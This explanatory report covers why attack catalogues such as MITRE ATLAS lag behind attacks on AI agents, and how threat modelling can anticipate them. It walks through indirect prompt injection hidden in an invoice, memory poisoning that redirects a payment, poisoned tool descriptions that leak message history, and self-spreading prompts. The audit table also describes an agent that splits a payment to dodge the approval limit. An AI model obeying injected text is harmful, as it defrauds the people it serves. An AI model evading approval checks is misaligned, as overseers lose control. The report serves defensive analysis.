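# Anticipating unrecorded attacks on AI agents: why attack catalogues lag and how threat modelling can look ahead

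## Attack catalogues, threat models and AI agents

An attack catalogue is a maintained list of attack methods, vulnerabilities or incidents, each with a name or number. Security teams use catalogues to compare notes, choose defences, and check a system against what has gone wrong elsewhere. A threat model is a structured account of one system: what it does, what could go wrong with it, who or what could cause that, and what its owners will do about it. A catalogue is the easiest place for threat modellers to look for things that could go wrong. This works less well for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and stored information to carry out several steps towards a goal. Agents are so new that much of what can go wrong with them has either not happened yet or not been recorded.

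### The kinds of catalogue

The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, which describes how attackers behave inside computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes it. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as stealing passwords or staying in the network after a restart, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The entries come from attacks that investigators have seen, and MITRE (2026) calls the catalogue "grounded in real-world observations". In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, the part on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate parts.

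A typical ATT&CK entry is T1001, Data Obfuscation, in which attackers disguise the traffic between themselves and a machine they have taken over. The entry is listed under the tactic Command and Control and includes a description, the platforms on which the technique works and references to published reports. MITRE also defines a field for the defences that a technique can bypass. Some entries already mention AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research programme with member companies, reproduces one on text characters that display as blanks. According to the entry, some attackers use these characters to hide instructions to AI systems in emails and documents.

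MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that the older models of computer security remain essential but miss some attack paths that AI introduces. ATLAS closely resembles ATT&CK. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), fourteen of the sixteen tactics link to an ATT&CK counterpart, all except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques (a figure that seems to include sub-techniques), 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS.

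The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list works on a much smaller scale, with each record covering one flaw in one product. A record has a number made up of a year and a serial, a short description and the affected versions. CVE-2026-25253, for example, concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent wiki's page on MITRE's catalogue, MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw included that one CVE and identified seven new techniques. A CVE record stops mattering to anyone who installs the update that fixes the flaw, but a technique usually still works after many such fixes.

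OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of ten risks. One list covers applications built on language models and another covers agents. Each entry is a category of risk, broader than most techniques. For example, LLM01:2025 covers all kinds of prompt injection, and ASI06, on the agent list, is Memory and Context Poisoning. The lists are short mainly so that developers can read one in an afternoon.

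Incident databases are organised around harms. Each entry in the AI Incident Database is a numbered event with the news reports about it, whether or not anyone has worked out how the harm was caused. Incident 634 is an alleged deepfake of a chief financial officer that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The ATLAS entry on deepfake-assisted phishing cites this incident and nine others from the database, so one catalogue can be a source for another.

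### One ATLAS entry, field by field

The entry below is for memory poisoning, an important attack on agents. MITRE added it in September 2025, in the same release that introduced the maturity field (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Memory | The short name, which makes sense only together with the parent's |
| ID | AML.T0080.000 | Technique 80, sub-technique 0 |
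| Parent | AML.T0080, AI Agent Context Poisoning | The broader technique of which this is one form |
| Tactic | Persistence | The attacker wants a lasting foothold |
| Description | Attackers manipulate a model's memory so that the change carries over into later sessions | How the technique works, in a paragraph |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | The types of system it applies to |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | It has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system |
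| Created | 30 September 2025 | The date of the entry, not of the attack |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 | The latest edit |
| References | None | Some other entries cite papers or incidents here |

PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data, lists one mitigation for MITRE's *Memory* technique, Memory Hardening (AML.M0031). MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive methods, D3FEND, also has a page for the technique, which repeats the definition but has no defensive material yet.

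The entry is deliberately general. It doesn't name a product or give specific wording, so an analyst still has to work out which stores in her own system count as memory, who can write to them, and how the agent uses their contents.

### What an agent is made of

Suppose that a wholesaler's accounts department has an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent has the usual parts, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes as a foundation model with memory, tools and connections to outside systems, operating in a loop of planning, acting and reflecting.

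The *model* takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. It keeps nothing between calls. Its *context* is all the text the surrounding software gives it for a single step: the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, any documents fetched so far, and the results of earlier steps. *Memory* is a store outside the model that persists between sessions. The software copies notes from it into the context when they seem relevant, and adds new notes as the work goes on.

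*Tools* are functions that the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, looking up a purchase order or making a bank transfer. Many agents discover and call them through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Permissions* determine which tools the agent may use, on whose behalf and up to what limit. The wholesaler's agent needs a clerk's approval to pay more than £5,000. An *orchestrator* divides the task among three *sub-agents*: one reads the mail, one compares invoices with orders, and one makes payments. Lazer and colleagues describe this pattern, with a coordinating agent that routes subtasks to specialised agents, all of which share short-term memory.

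On Friday a clerk types "Pay the supplier invoices that came in this week." The software adds that sentence to the orchestrator's context, along with the standing instructions and a few notes from memory, perhaps that one supplier always invoices in two parts. The model produces a plan. The mail sub-agent searches the inbox, which brings the full text of eleven invoices into its context, and returns a table of suppliers, amounts and account numbers. The checking sub-agent looks up the corresponding orders and finds that ten invoices match. The payment sub-agent pays the nine that are under £5,000 and asks the clerk about the tenth. The orchestrator reports the invoice that didn't match and saves a note to memory about a supplier's new invoice layout.

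The clerk made one request and one decision. Lazer and colleagues rate autonomy from 0 (a single response to a single request) to 4 (continuous planning, acting and learning). This agent is at about level 3, where a system plans and acts with little oversight, and where Lazer and colleagues rate the security risk as high.

### Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning

Outsiders wrote the eleven invoices, and their text went into the same context as the company's instructions. This mixing makes *prompt injection* possible. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explains that many systems process instructions and data together, so a model may treat an attacker's text as a trusted instruction when it should only analyse it. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides it in something the agent will read while working,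 such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The attacker then needs no account on the system and no direct contact with the agent.

ATLAS includes a case study, dated 3 February 2026, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw. According to the summary on PromptRiskDB, OpenClaw read a web page containing a hidden instruction and silently ran a malicious script. The researchers carried out the attack as an exercise, using a real product.

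*Memory poisoning* means planting false facts or instructions in an agent's stored memory so that they influence later tasks. It is possible because ordinary conversation can change the memory. A user can tell an assistant to remember a preference, and hostile text that reaches the model can do the same. The attack has two stages, which may be weeks apart. *Insertion* is when the hostile content enters the system, and *activation* is when it takes effect. Activation does not require a second mistake by the victim. *ASI06*, a chapter on the OWASP entry in an online guide, stresses that the attacker does not need continuing access, since one poisoned interaction can affect every later one.

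Companies already try this for advertising. Automation Switch, a website on AI tools, quotes a February 2026 Microsoft report that found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies over 60 days, all meant to plant promotional material in the memory of AI assistants. Some of the prompts were inside links, and the user only had to click. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure does not show how many assistants went on to recommend anything. The attempts do show that people use the method outside laboratories and authorised tests, although the July 2026 ATLAS data still grade it as Demonstrated.

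### The four questions of a threat model

Engineers have thought systematically about threats to computers for decades, and their methods differ in detail. Most of them come down to four questions.

1. What are we building?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What will we do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

For the invoice agent, the answer to the first question is a diagram of the parts above. Arrows show the data that moves between them, and a line marks every *trust boundary*, the point where data or authority passes between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. The mailbox is one, because anybody can email it. The system's *attack surface* is all the points where outsiders or untrusted content can influence it.

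Answering the second question produces a list of threats. An analyst can draw on experience, on a prompt list such as STRIDE (six general types of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege), or on a catalogue. For the wholesaler, one threat might be that text in an invoice changes the information about a supplier in the agent's memory. To answer the third question, the company decides what to do about each threat. It might forbid the agent to store bank details, have a clerk phone the supplier before any change of account, or accept the risk because the sums are small. To answer the fourth, somebody checks whether the diagram matches the system the company runs, whether the list has obvious gaps, and whether the defences work.

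Catalogues help mainly with the second question. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends using ATLAS to support threat modelling, arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". But working through ATLAS can become a checkbox exercise too. The catalogue covers attacks that have occurred or been demonstrated in other people's systems, while the second question is about the team's own system.

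### Three meanings of a "new" attack

People call an attack new in at least three senses, and a defender needs a different remedy for each.

An attack may be absent from the catalogue in use, which makes it an *unrecorded attack*. This label depends on the catalogue as much as on the attack. For example, according to the dates in MITRE's data, ATLAS had no entry for memory poisoning until 30 September 2025, and adding the entry did not change the risk to any agent that day. Researchers may already know an unrecorded attack well, or another catalogue may list it, so wider reading will sometimes uncover it.

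An undiscovered vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that nobody has found yet, or that only an attacker has found. It has no CVE number, but the method of exploiting it may be well known. Since February 2023, ATLAS has had an entry for attacks on weaknesses in internet-facing software, which covers even flaws that programmers have not yet introduced. Code review and testing find such flaws. More catalogue entries would not help much, because the category is already listed and only the particular bug is unknown.

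Other attacks combine known techniques in a way nobody has recorded. In the wholesaler's case, a criminal sends an invoice for a small, plausible sum. The attached file contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, to remember that a certain paper supplier has changed banks. The mail sub-agent reads the instruction, and the false account number goes into memory. Three weeks later, the real supplier sends an invoice for £4,200. It matches the order and is under the limit, so the agent pays the money into the criminal's account.

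Every step has an ATLAS entry. Getting hostile text in through an email or invoice is AML.T0093, the hidden instruction is AML.T0051.001, the false memory is AML.T0080.000, and the misuse of the payment tool is AML.T0053. A team could find some defence against each of the four and still lose the money. The mail filter checks for malicious software and finds none. The payment check compares the invoice with the order, and both are genuine. The attack succeeds because the payment relies on a note that an outsider managed to write, and that connection exists only in this design.

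ATLAS does record sequences in its case studies, but only ones that somebody has already carried out. It could hardly list every possible sequence, since its 170 entries can form about 800 million ordered chains of four different techniques. Nearly all of these are surely nonsense, and finding the few that make sense requires knowledge of the system under attack, which its owners have and a catalogue's editors do not.

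Organisations are giving agents memory, tools and sub-agents faster than anyone finds, reports and classifies the attacks these additions make possible. A defender who relies only on attack catalogues therefore misses some of the risk and cannot tell how much. The problem is to find the missing attacks by reasoning about the system itself, before someone discovers them in use.

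## How an attack enters a catalogue and how long that takes

An attack on an AI agent becomes possible when somebody switches on the feature it exploits. Before it can appear in ATT&CK or ATLAS, somebody has to find it and make it public. MITRE's editors then have to accept the evidence, name the attack and release a new version of the catalogue. The *recording lag* is the time from switching on the feature to that release. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the attack never enters the catalogue.

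Suppose that, in the wholesaler's invoice fraud, the company gives its agent a memory on 1 March and the criminal is the first person to think of hiding instructions in white type.

### Finding the attack

The lag starts on 1 March, weeks before the criminal does anything. Researchers often find attacks on popular products within months. OpenAI began testing a memory feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, and by May the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a document could plant false memories in it. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on MCP tool descriptions in April 2025. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account or download an MCP server. But no outside researcher has access to the wholesaler's agent, so the first outsider to study it may well be a thief.

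The victim then has to notice the attack. The criminal's invoice arrives on 6 April, and the agent saves the false account number to its memory. On 27 April the agent pays £4,200 to the wrong account. The real supplier waits 30 days before asking for its money. The accounts manager suspects that somebody has broken into the supplier's email, a common method in this kind of fraud, and a technician doesn't open the agent's memory and read the note until 10 June. That is 65 days after the note was planted and 101 days after the attack became possible. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the technician can't tell which email planted the note and can report only a wrong payment.

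Some companies can look for attacks on a much larger scale. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its own telemetry and found hidden instructions on live web pages, including one page designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google's researchers used a store of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. They concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media. A web crawl can't reach private mailboxes either, so a search like Google's wouldn't find the criminal's invoice.

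### Making it public

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor first and publish after the fix, which can come quickly. In December 2025 the company Aikido Security disclosed that text in a bug report could take over AI agents used in software development. One of its researchers had proved this on a Google project, and Google fixed the problem within four days (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*). Vendors don't always agree that there is anything to fix. In April 2026, when OX Security disclosed what SmarterArticles calls a systemic flaw in MCP, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional.

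A victim has less reason to publish than a researcher does. The wholesaler wants its money back and doesn't want its customers to hear that it paid a fraudster. It may reach an arrangement with its bank and supplier, forbid the agent to store bank details, and tell nobody else. This is normal in computer security. MITRE (2020), in its paper on the design of ATT&CK, acknowledges that organisations never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover.

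A public report may also contain too little detail to use. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their owners' actions to ATT&CK techniques. It chose these from a larger group of banned accounts because it knew enough about them to do the matching. That is reasonable, but the results leave out anything unusual in the less well-documented cases.

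### What counts as evidence

MITRE applies a much stricter rule to ATT&CK than to ATLAS. According to *Contribute*, MITRE's page of instructions for outsiders, the ATT&CK editors accept only techniques that real attackers have used. This excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises, in which an organisation has people attack it to test its defences. Contributors must supply evidence, preferably clear public references. The editors also give priority to common behaviour, so they may leave out a rare attack that meets the standard.

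The rule was looser in 2020, when MITRE listed four kinds of acceptable evidence. Three were public reports of real use, private reports if the technique itself was publicly known, and circumstantial signs that attackers were using something nobody would discuss openly. The fourth, "Unreported", covered techniques from published research with no known criminal use, which the editors could include if they thought attackers were likely to adopt them.

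MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists published research as a source for ATT&CK, on the grounds that attackers often adopt new methods quickly. But that page describes ATT&CK as having two parts when it now has three, so the stricter *Contribute* page is probably the better guide to current practice. Research alone should therefore no longer be enough for a new ATT&CK entry, though older entries may rest on it.

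In 2020, MITRE made a good argument for being strict about what enters ATT&CK. Defenders have limited time, and a catalogue full of techniques too awkward for criminals to bother with would waste it. The drawback is that ATT&CK lists an attack only after someone has suffered it.

ATLAS can include attacks that no real attacker has yet used. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded the evidence for each technique at one of three levels.

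| Level | Evidence required | Example in the July 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | A malicious tool returns results that contain instructions to the agent (AML.T0110.002) |
| Demonstrated | It works in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system | Memory poisoning (AML.T0080.000) |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident | A tool has malicious code hidden inside it (AML.T0110.001) |

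Only "Realized" comes close to what the ATT&CK editors ask for. If a researcher reproduced the invoice fraud on a test system, she could submit it to the ATLAS editors, but the ATT&CK editors would reject it. MITRE (2026) has also added a filter to the ATLAS website that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

The levels are less reliable as a record of what criminals are doing. In the July 2026 data, MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing as only Feasible, although the same entry cites the Arup case and other reported frauds. That grade looks like a mistake. Indirect prompt injection is harder to judge. It was still graded Demonstrated in July, months after Unit 42 and others had reported it on live web pages, but MITRE could fairly argue that a page with hidden instructions isn't an incident until an agent obeys them. A low grade shows only that MITRE has not registered a real attack,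 and one may well have happened.

### Naming and release

Once the editors accept that an attack is real, they decide where it belongs. According to MITRE's 2020 paper, they can create a technique, create a sub-technique under an existing one, or widen an existing entry to cover it. They ask what the attacker achieves, how the attack works, and whether defenders would need a different way to detect or prevent it. If the attack isn't conceptually different in how people carry it out or defend against it, it goes into an existing entry. Contributors have to search the catalogue first and explain why their example is different. MITRE uses many contributions to strengthen entries it already has.

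This is sensible, but it would lose most of what matters about the invoice fraud. ATLAS already lists every step, so its editors would probably not add a new technique. A case study could record how the steps were combined, if the wholesaler allowed someone to write one.

New kinds of attack are also hard to classify while there are few examples. MITRE added LLM Plugin Compromise in October 2023 and renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation two years later. It added tool poisoning as a single technique on 30 March 2026, then divided it four months later according to whether the attacker tampers with the tool's description, its code or its results. MITRE now also explains that a legitimate tool fetching poisoned data belongs under a different technique, and that ordinary malware packaged as an agent tool may not count as tool poisoning.

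A finished entry then waits for the next release. Based on the dates in MITRE's *Version History* and the October 2026 release notes, the twelve gaps between major ATT&CK releases since October 2020 range from 168 to 191 days, with a mean of 181. An entry that is ready on a random day waits about three months on average, and up to about six. The smaller releases in between mostly correct errors. Growth is also modest. Between April and October 2026, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew by a net five techniques and four sub-techniques, based on MITRE's totals for the two releases.

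MITRE used to release ATLAS irregularly, with releases listed for March 2024, October 2024 and March 2025. Entries tended to arrive in batches, and at least seventeen of those in the July 2026 file are dated 12 March 2025. Seventeen attacks are unlikely to have become ready for inclusion in the same week, so the dates probably reflect the editors' schedule more than the attacks themselves. MITRE has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

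Entries can also disappear. Version 12 of ATT&CK, released in October 2022, dropped a technique for delivering malicious apps to phones by unusual routes. MITRE restored it in the October 2026 version, so anyone who relied on the current list went without the entry for nearly four years.

### Reaching defenders' tools

The recording lag ends with the release, but most companies don't read catalogues; they buy security software and expect it to keep up. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS is available in STIX 2.1, a standard format that security products can import automatically. But an imported entry is only a label, and somebody still has to write a rule that recognises the attack.

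For ATT&CK, MITRE does much of this work itself. The October 2026 release has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks and 703 detection strategies to go with them, by MITRE's count. A detection strategy also needs the right records. To spot the invoice fraud, a rule would need a log of every note that the agent writes to memory, together with the document that prompted it. If the agent's software keeps no such log, somebody has to change the agent before the wholesaler can use the rule.

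Reorganising a catalogue also makes work for its users. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and published guidance on making the change. The split may well be an improvement, but every company that had labelled its alerts with the old tactic had to relabel them. This work often falls to the same people who write rules for new attacks.

### The size of the backlog

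How many attacks are waiting for an entry at any given time? Queueing theory has a simple result, Little's law, that gives a rough answer. If 60 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for ten minutes on average, there will be about ten customers in the shop at any moment. For attacks, the formula becomes:

**unrecorded attacks = rate of new attacks × mean recording lag**

Suppose, using invented figures, that four new attacks on agents become possible each month and the mean lag before an attack is recorded is nine months. The backlog of unrecorded attacks is then 4 × 9 = 36. In the simplest case, every attack takes exactly nine months to record, so the backlog is every attack that became possible in the last nine months.

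Faster publication shortens only part of the lag. The table below divides the nine months among the stages. The figures are again invented, except for the waits for release, which follow from the schedules.

| Stage | Months, with half-yearly releases | Months, with monthly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | 3 | 3 |
| Making it public | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gathering acceptable evidence | 1 | 1 |
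| Naming it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for a release | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Mean recording lag** | **9** | **6.5** |
| **Backlog at 4 attacks a month** | **36** | **26** |

Publishing six times as often cuts the backlog by a little over a quarter. If MITRE published every entry the moment it was ready, 24 attacks would still be waiting, because most of the delay comes before the editors have anything to publish. A rise in the rate of new attacks could easily cancel the gain. At six new attacks a month, the backlog with monthly releases would be 39, more than it was before releases became more frequent. Such a rise is plausible, since companies keep adding features to agents and AI makes attackers faster. SmarterArticles cites VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked machines, which one developer wrote in under a week with AI assistance.

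The formula holds for long-run averages and assumes that every attack is eventually recorded. Suppose instead that one of the four new attacks each month never is, because nobody notices it or the victim keeps quiet. The other three would form a steady backlog of 27, while those never recorded would accumulate at twelve a year. After two years there would be 51 unrecorded attacks, and the number would keep growing however often MITRE published.

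Both inputs are also hard to measure. Nobody can count new attacks as they become possible, because some have not been found yet. An estimate of the mean lag based on a catalogue includes only the attacks already recorded there. An attack that became possible in January 2026 and takes two years to record can't affect an average calculated in 2026, so such averages come out too low. The formula is more useful for working out which improvements would help most than for producing a figure to report to the board.

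### Four attacks from description to entry

A few attacks are documented well enough to be dated. The table below uses ATLAS for the catalogue entries because its editors accept evidence earlier than ATT&CK's do.

| Attack | Detailed description | Demonstration on a product | Use in the wild | ATLAS entry | Description to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | 2023, Bing Chat | By 2025 | 25 October 2023 | 8 months |
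| Memory poisoning | May 2024 | May 2024, ChatGPT | By February 2026 | 30 September 2025 | 16 months |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | April 2025 | April 2025, a WhatsApp connector | None recorded in ATLAS by July 2026 | 30 March 2026 for poisoned tools; 31 July 2026 for descriptions | About 12 or 16 months |
| Self-spreading prompts | March 2024 | Test email assistants only, March 2024 | None recorded in ATLAS by July 2026 | 12 March 2025 | 12 months |

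**Indirect prompt injection** entered a catalogue fastest. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, and it was in ATLAS by October. Evidence of criminal use came later. MITRE cites a 2025 report by the security company Check Point on malware containing a prompt injection meant to mislead any AI system that inspected the file. There may well have been earlier cases.

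The attack is now fairly common. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's detections rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly one per cent of the prompts it observed. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often such instructions occur on web pages, because earlier work had shown the attack mainly in controlled settings. They note that site owners and contributors, as well as criminals, can plant instructions, which makes it harder to say when the first real attack happened.

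**Memory poisoning** entered ATLAS 16 months after Rehberger demonstrated it on ChatGPT, and about five months before Microsoft reported that companies were planting advertisements in assistants' memories. ATLAS's looser evidence rule gave defenders a useful warning. Under ATT&CK's rule, Microsoft's report could have been the first acceptable evidence. In that case, the technique could have entered ATT&CK no earlier than the next half-yearly release, on 28 April 2026, seven months after it entered ATLAS.

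**Poisoned tool descriptions** exploit the way an agent chooses its tools. The software puts each MCP tool's written description in the model's context, so an attacker can hide instructions there. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, as SmarterArticles describes it, the user installs a harmless tool that supplies a random fact of the day, alongside a genuine WhatsApp connector. The attacker later changes the random-fact tool's description, adding instructions about how to use the WhatsApp connector. The agent then sends the user's message history to the attacker's phone number through the connector, which the user has already approved. The attack works even if the agent only reads the malicious tool's description and never runs the tool.

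How long this attack took to enter ATLAS depends on which entry counts. ATLAS added an entry for tool poisoning in general after about 12 months, and one specifically for tool descriptions after nearly 16. Vectra AI dates another entry, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, to February 2026, which would make the wait ten months. The July data no longer has an entry under that name, and MITRE seems to have merged it into a broader one.

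Criminals have used malicious MCP servers. In the best-known early case, reported by the security company Koi in September 2025, a connector for the email service Postmark had a backdoor in its code. MITRE cites the report in its entry on tools with malicious implementations, and gives the example of an email tool that sends the user's message as requested while secretly copying in the attacker. Such a tool doesn't need to mislead the model, because ordinary code carries out the theft. The Postmark case came six months before ATLAS had its general entry on tool poisoning, so the catalogue was behind the criminals in this case, even under the looser evidence rule.

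**Self-spreading prompts** make a model copy the attacker's text into its output, where other agents read it and copy it again. In *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built such a worm and named it Morris II after the 1988 internet worm. They tested it on email assistants they had built with commercial models. The ATLAS release of October 2024, seven months after the paper, had no entry for the technique. The next release, in March 2025, added one.

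These intervals would be longer if measured from February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues' paper also discussed attacks that persist in an agent's memory and attacks that spread from one model to another. From that date, memory poisoning took 31 months to reach ATLAS and self-spreading prompts took 25. A company planning an agent in 2023 could have read about three of the four attacks in that one paper, two of them more than two years before they were added to ATLAS.

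The entry dates are slightly uncertain. For example, MITRE's release notes list triggered prompt injection as new in September 2025, but the data file gives 4 November. An error of a few weeks makes little difference to intervals of a year. The "None recorded" cells are weaker evidence. The July data still grade indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning as Demonstrated, although both had been seen outside the laboratory by then, and MITRE could be just as far behind on the other two.

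### Predictions that have not come true

All four attacks are in the table because they are famous, which is partly because they worked. Their average wait of about a year is a poor estimate for attacks in general, since editors probably hear about well-publicised attacks sooner than obscure ones. The table also gives the impression that researchers' warnings usually come true, because nobody keeps a comparable list of warnings that didn't.

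In 2017 and 2018, researchers showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign, and many people expected attacks on self-driving cars to follow. Nearly a decade later, there is no well-known case of anyone causing a crash this way. The attack was feasible but not much use, since a vandal can simply take the sign down. ATT&CK's evidence rule exists to keep out such techniques.

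Self-spreading prompts may turn out to be another example. In July 2026, 28 months after the Morris II paper, MITRE had still found no real incident that met its standards. But it seems too early to call the prediction a failure, because a prompt can spread only if many agents read each other's messages and have permission to send their own. Few companies had agents like that in 2024, though more do now.

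A fairer test would be to collect every attack on language models that researchers proposed in 2023, including the forgotten ones, and check what became of each. That would show how often a published warning leads to a real attack, and how much effort a defender who works from research papers can expect to spend on attacks that never happen.

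## Checking what the catalogues leave out

An analyst can check how well a catalogue covers one system, even though nobody can count all the attacks that remain unrecorded. She lists what could go wrong with the agent, looks for each item in the catalogue, and studies whatever she can't find. Several organisations have run larger checks of this kind, and their results seem to conflict. Anthropic fitted all 13,873 hostile actions it studied into ATT&CK, while MITRE found seven new techniques when it investigated a single agent. The results differ mostly because the two organisations examined different things.

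### Auditing the invoice agent

To find attacks that ATLAS leaves out, an analyst has to start from the diagram of the agent and describe each possible event before she opens the catalogue. If she starts by reading ATLAS and asking whether each entry could happen to the wholesaler, she can learn which known attacks apply, but she can't find the ones that are missing.

She should also avoid the catalogue's vocabulary. If she writes "memory poisoning", it is bound to match, because the catalogue has an entry on that subject. She has to check whether the entry covers what worries her if she instead writes "Text in an invoice changes the account number that the agent has on file for a supplier". She then notes the most relevant entry and anything in her sentence that it doesn't cover. The table below does this for five events, using the July 2026 data from MITRE (2026).

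| Event | Related ATLAS entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice gives the mail sub-agent an instruction | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | Nothing important |
| The maker of a purchase-order tool wins users, then adds hidden instructions to the tool's description in an update | AML.T0109, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull, and AML.T0110.000, on tool definitions | Nothing important |
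| The mail sub-agent puts a false account number in its table, and the payment sub-agent uses it | AML.TA0015, the Lateral Movement tactic | The attacker never takes control of the payment sub-agent, which works as designed |
| A note planted on 6 April redirects a payment on 27 April | AML.T0080.000, memory, and AML.T0053, tool invocation | The connection between the two |
| A clerk tells the agent to clear all bills today, and it splits one of £9,000 into two payments of £4,500 to avoid asking for approval | None | There is no attacker |

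The last row describes an accident, which falls outside ATLAS because MITRE's definitions of all sixteen tactics begin with the words "The adversary is". That is a reasonable limit for a catalogue of attacks, but the wholesaler would still have made a payment that nobody approved.

A match can also mislead if the catalogue entry is too broad. AML.T0053 covers the misuse of an agent's tools, which describes almost any harm that an agent with a payment tool could do. The third column is meant to keep the analyst from accepting such broad matches, which would soon leave her with a table that has no gaps but very little information.

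### Checking the release

Before reporting a gap, the analyst should check whether the catalogue's newest release has filled it. The table shows how fast the two MITRE catalogues have grown.

| Catalogue | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK for company networks, v16, October 2024 | 14 | 203 | 453 |
| ATT&CK for company networks, v19, April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| ATT&CK for company networks, v20, October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |
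| ATLAS, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| ATLAS, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| ATLAS, 2026, by EC-Council's count | 16 | 170 in total | (included) |

This part of ATT&CK grew by about 8 per cent in two years, while ATLAS grew by about half in roughly one year. A list of gaps in ATLAS therefore goes out of date much faster than a list of gaps in ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 45 of the new ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques to a project in which MITRE worked with 16 companies, five of them banks.

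Secondary sources often miss these changes. The wiki page *MITRE ATLAS* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for the February 2026 release, the same totals as in November. But it also reports 18 new techniques in the first quarter of 2026, so the totals are probably out of date.

In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, drafted a list of six techniques that it considered missing from the catalogues. Its ATLAS figures came from MITRE's September 2025 release. It also used version 16 of ATT&CK, which MITRE had replaced in April 2025, when the current version was 18.1. Its points about lateral movement, command and control, and credentials all look different when checked against the July 2026 data.

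*Lateral movement* means getting from one part of a system to another. ATLAS had no such tactic in September 2025, so the Alliance was right about the release it used, but MITRE added the tactic on 27 October, about five months before the draft. The definition lists AI agents as valuable targets, because they often have more permissions than ordinary users, along with model registries, databases and training pipelines that an attacker might move towards. It describes an attacker who gains access to these components or takes control of them. The invoice fraud requires less, because the criminal only has to get a false number into a table that another sub-agent trusts. A narrower version of the gap may therefore still be open.

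*Command and control* means sending orders to a system the attacker has already taken over. This tactic has been in ATLAS since April 2024, so the Alliance's count of 15 tactics already included it. MITRE has since added techniques specific to AI. In one, dated 30 January 2026, the attacker uses the victim's own agent to fetch and carry out commands. MITRE's *AI Service API* describes another, which *MITRE ATLAS* also dates to January, where the attacker hides the commands in a program's normal traffic with an AI service. In June MITRE added a third, in which malware opens a public AI assistant in a browser and asks it to fetch a web page belonging to the attacker. The assistant's reply contains the orders, and to a network monitor the exchange looks like an employee using a chatbot.

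The September 2025 release already included two techniques for stealing *credentials*, such as passwords and keys. One takes them from the document store that an AI system searches, and the other takes them from an agent's configuration. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes a third, in which the attacker uses the agent's tools to look for passwords in places such as SharePoint, Slack or a code repository. None of these covers the invoice fraud, where the criminal doesn't need to steal a password because the payment sub-agent already has permission to use the bank account. The criminal only needs to influence how the sub-agent uses it.

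The Alliance was therefore partly right, but the list needed checking on the day it appeared. A list of gaps can lag just as a catalogue does, so each entry should state which catalogue release the analyst checked and when.

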